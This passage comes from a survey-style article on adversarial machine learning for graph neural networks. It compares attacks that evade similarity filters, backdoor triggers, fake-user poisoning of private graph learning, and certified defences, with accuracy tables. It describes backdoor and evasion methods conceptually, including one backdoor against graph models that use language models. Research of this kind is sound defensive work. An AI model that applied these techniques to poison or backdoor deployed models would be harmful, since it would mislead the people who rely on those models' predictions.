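| Citeseer | 74.7 → 61.1 | 75.1 → 71.2 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 86.0 → 80.9 | 91.4 → 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv | 67.0 → 45.6 | 71.0 → 64.3 | 52.5 |

The best similarity-based defence scored 85.7% on clean Cora, and the ordinary attack lowered its score by less than three points. When the attack included the homophily term, no similarity-based defence scored above 42.2%, almost 20 points below the feature-only baseline. These defences fell below the baseline on all four graphs. The strongest combinations stayed above it, though by only half a point on Computers. On Cora, the best robust model without those additions reached 70.3%, so defences that do not rely on similarity held up much better.

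The term makes the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN, and more so as λ grows. But averaged over all the models, accuracy on Cora under ATDGIA was 58.1% with the term and 61.1% without it. An attacker who does not know whether there is a filter therefore has good reason to include the term.

Results for attacks on chosen nodes vary more by graph. On Reddit, a network of posts, the term reduced the best similarity-based defence's score from 91.3% to 64.1%, but the best combination still scored 88.9%. On Aminer, an academic graph, even the best combination fell to 28.9%, below the feature-only baseline's 32.8%.

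### Changing the features themselves

All the signals in the previous sections use the features, or predictions made from them, to assess edges. An attacker who can edit features can therefore corrupt these signals, and the filter may then make the attack worse.

In the toy graph, suppose the attacker adds the edge ae and changes the features of e from (0,0,0,1) to (0,1,0,0). Node e now shares a word with a, so the injected edge has a Jaccard similarity of 1/2. But e no longer shares any word with its genuine neighbour d, so a filter with a threshold of 0 deletes de. Without the filter, e's average would be 0. With the filter it is 0.67, so e is misclassified. The feature-only baseline also misclassifies e, because e's own score is now 1.

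Few defences address attackers who change node features. Of the seven defences Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only GCN-SVD tries to, by applying its low-rank approximation to the features as well. In preliminary experiments, it was hardly more robust than an undefended GCN, even to feature changes planned without knowledge of the defence.

Feature attacks also need a different baseline, since a feature-only classifier is no longer immune. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores features. The harmonic method from the section on the Laplacian is an example. But no baseline is immune to an attacker who can change both edges and features. Such attacks are also hard to compare with edge attacks, because there is no agreed way to weigh a changed word against a changed edge.

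### Backdoors and fake users

Several attacks since 2025 combine these ideas in backdoors. The attacker plants a trigger pattern at some training nodes and labels those nodes with a chosen class. A model trained on this graph learns to associate the trigger with the class. The attacker can then make the model misclassify any node by giving it the trigger, while the model classifies nodes without the trigger normally.

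*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four backdoor attacks. GTA attaches a small group of new nodes to each target without regard to similarity. UGBA also attaches new nodes but makes them resemble the target, and DPGBA makes the new nodes' features fit the overall distribution of the data. SPEAR adds no edges and changes only some of the target's own features. The table gives the share of Cora test nodes with a trigger that were assigned to the attacker's class by the model.

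| Attack | GCN, no defence | Pruning by cosine similarity | GNNGuard | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.8% | 20.6% | 39.0% | 0% |
| UGBA | 99.6% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 96.6% | 20.8% | 89.4% | 0% |
| SPEAR | 97.3% | 99.6% | 52.6% | 0% |

Pruning worked against GTA but not against UGBA, which is designed to keep similarity high, or SPEAR, which injects no edges. GNNGuard also uses cosine similarity, yet it did much better than pruning against UGBA and much worse against DPGBA. On a citation graph of 169,000 papers, however, 78.7% of UGBA attacks succeeded against GNNGuard.

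CoGBD, a defence proposed by Pan and colleagues, recovers a similarity signal by comparing each node with its whole neighbourhood. A trigger has to push a node towards the attacker's class, so the node's features should fit its neighbours less well than before. On Cora, the average cosine similarity between a node and its neighbourhood was 0.177 for clean nodes, 0.125 for UGBA's targets and 0.121 for SPEAR's. CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and its neighbourhood's features, then treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. Across four graphs and four attacks, the highest attack success rate against CoGBD was 7.3%.

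Pan and colleagues also prove that any effective backdoor lowers the expected homophily of its targets. A defender may still be unable to tell the targets from clean nodes, because two groups with different averages can overlap almost completely. On Flickr, a graph of images, the average homophily was 0.310 for SPEAR's targets and 0.320 for clean nodes. All four attacks are older than CoGBD, so none of them tries to keep the reconstruction error low.

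Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that trigger nodes from GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are far more similar to one another than clean nodes are. With GTA and DPGBA, almost all trigger nodes on Cora had nearly the same features. UGBA's trigger nodes varied more, but they resembled distant nodes as well as their own targets, whereas genuine neighbours normally do not resemble distant nodes. The trigger nodes also tended to have the same number of links. Their defence, SimGuard, therefore searches for dense clusters of nodes with nearly identical features and degrees. Keeping each new node similar to its target thus creates a detectable pattern, at least when one generator produces all the nodes. An attacker's obvious next step is to vary the triggers.

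Other backdoors do not need suspicious edges. In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the trigger is a change to a node's own features. The attacker also deletes some of the node's edges, chosen by similarity, so that averaging over many neighbours doesn't dilute the trigger. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) tests a backdoor on graph models that use language models to read each node's text, and reports that the backdoor persists after the defender prunes edges with a similarity below 0.2.

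Fake accounts can exploit privacy protection in a similar way. In locally private graph learning, each user adds random noise to their own data before sending it to a server, which averages over neighbours to reduce the noise. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) links one fake user to each targeted user and has the fake users send extreme values that are still within the range the noise could produce. Accuracy on the targeted users fell from 84.2% to 66.1% for a GCN on Cora, and from 78.5% to 55.0% for GraphSAGE on Pubmed.

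He and colleagues then compared the distribution of similarities in each graph before and after the attack and found no significant shift. This is a weak test, because giving a few per cent of users one extra neighbour barely changes the distribution over all users. The homophily ratio of a whole graph barely moves under attack for the same reason. A filter that judges edges individually might do better, but the privacy noise makes genuine neighbours look dissimilar too.

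### Attackers who do not know the defence

Adaptive attacks are a worst case. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, so transfer attacks also matter for security. Similarity filters often stop transfer attacks. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, for example, changing a single edge flipped GNNGuard's predictions for only about 5% of targets on the citation networks.

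Besides its transfer attacks, the benchmark includes one attack that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, a version of PR-BCD. It made only a marginal difference, but this is weak evidence of robustness because an attack can fail for technical reasons. PR-BCD follows the gradient of the model's loss, and with a hard cutoff like GNNGuard's, that gradient may not show how an edge would affect the prediction. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks often became much stronger when planned on a version of the defence with such components smoothed or switched off.

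Even defenders who attack their own models tend to overestimate how robust those models are. Soft-Median-GDC's developers tested it with attacks aimed at the defended model, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found stronger ones. Stronger attacks may also be found against RUNG, whose good results against adaptive attacks come from its own developers.

A stronger objection to relying on the attacker's ignorance is that getting past a similarity filter takes very little knowledge. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the attacker knew nothing about the target model and guessed that the defender might check similarity. Anyone who has read about these defences since 2019 could make the same guess. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes the general problem that defences based on a specific property of clean graphs fail because an attacker can impose the same property on the attack.

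An attack designed for one defence may also succeed against another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the most damaging attack on a model was the one designed for it, but attacks designed for Pro-GNN transferred well to other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, GCN-SVD would have partly passed a test that left out the graphs designed for it, yet adaptive attacks with a 2% budget reduced its accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%.

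A defender can't count on every attacker ignoring feature similarity. A spammer who links thousands of accounts more or less at random is unlikely to check whether their profiles match, so a similarity filter hinders the spammer considerably. Someone who stands to gain from one particular misclassification can take the time to choose a similar-looking neighbour. This attacker needs to know the target's features, which are public for a scientific paper but often not for a bank account.

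*GPromptShield* describes an alternative that avoids choosing a property by hand. A detector learns to separate the graph's own edges from edges generated by attacks, on the view that adversarial edges are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the graph normally produces. The method still relies on an assumption about what adversarial edges look like, because the detector can recognise only edges that resemble those in its training set. Its success therefore depends on how varied the training attacks were.

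### Guarantees that hold for any attacker

A certificate gives a number of changes below which no attack can alter a prediction, however natural the new edges look, so it doesn't depend on guessing what the attacker will do. The certificates in the previous section came from random sampling. Two papers from 2025 give deterministic certificates, which have no chance of error.

*AGNNCert* (2025) divides a graph into subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and takes a vote. In one version, adding or deleting an edge affects only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 100 subgraphs vote for class P and 40 for class Q, nine changed edges can turn the vote into 51 to 49 at worst, so the prediction is safe against any nine additions or deletions. A new node with three edges can change up to three votes in this version, but only one in a second version that divides the graph by nodes.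 Changing a node's features counts as changing all of its edges, so the guarantee also covers attacks on features.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to training. It assumes the attacker knows all the training data and may change a limited number of edges, nodes and features in any way.

In a sparse graph, using more subgraphs lets the vote withstand more changes but leaves few edges in each subgraph. If a defender split the 5,069 edges of the reduced Cora graph evenly into 100 subgraphs, each would have about 51 edges for 2,485 papers. At least 95% of the papers in each subgraph would have no neighbours, so the classifier would vote almost entirely on features. Ten subgraphs would have about 500 edges each, but even a unanimous vote could withstand only four changes.
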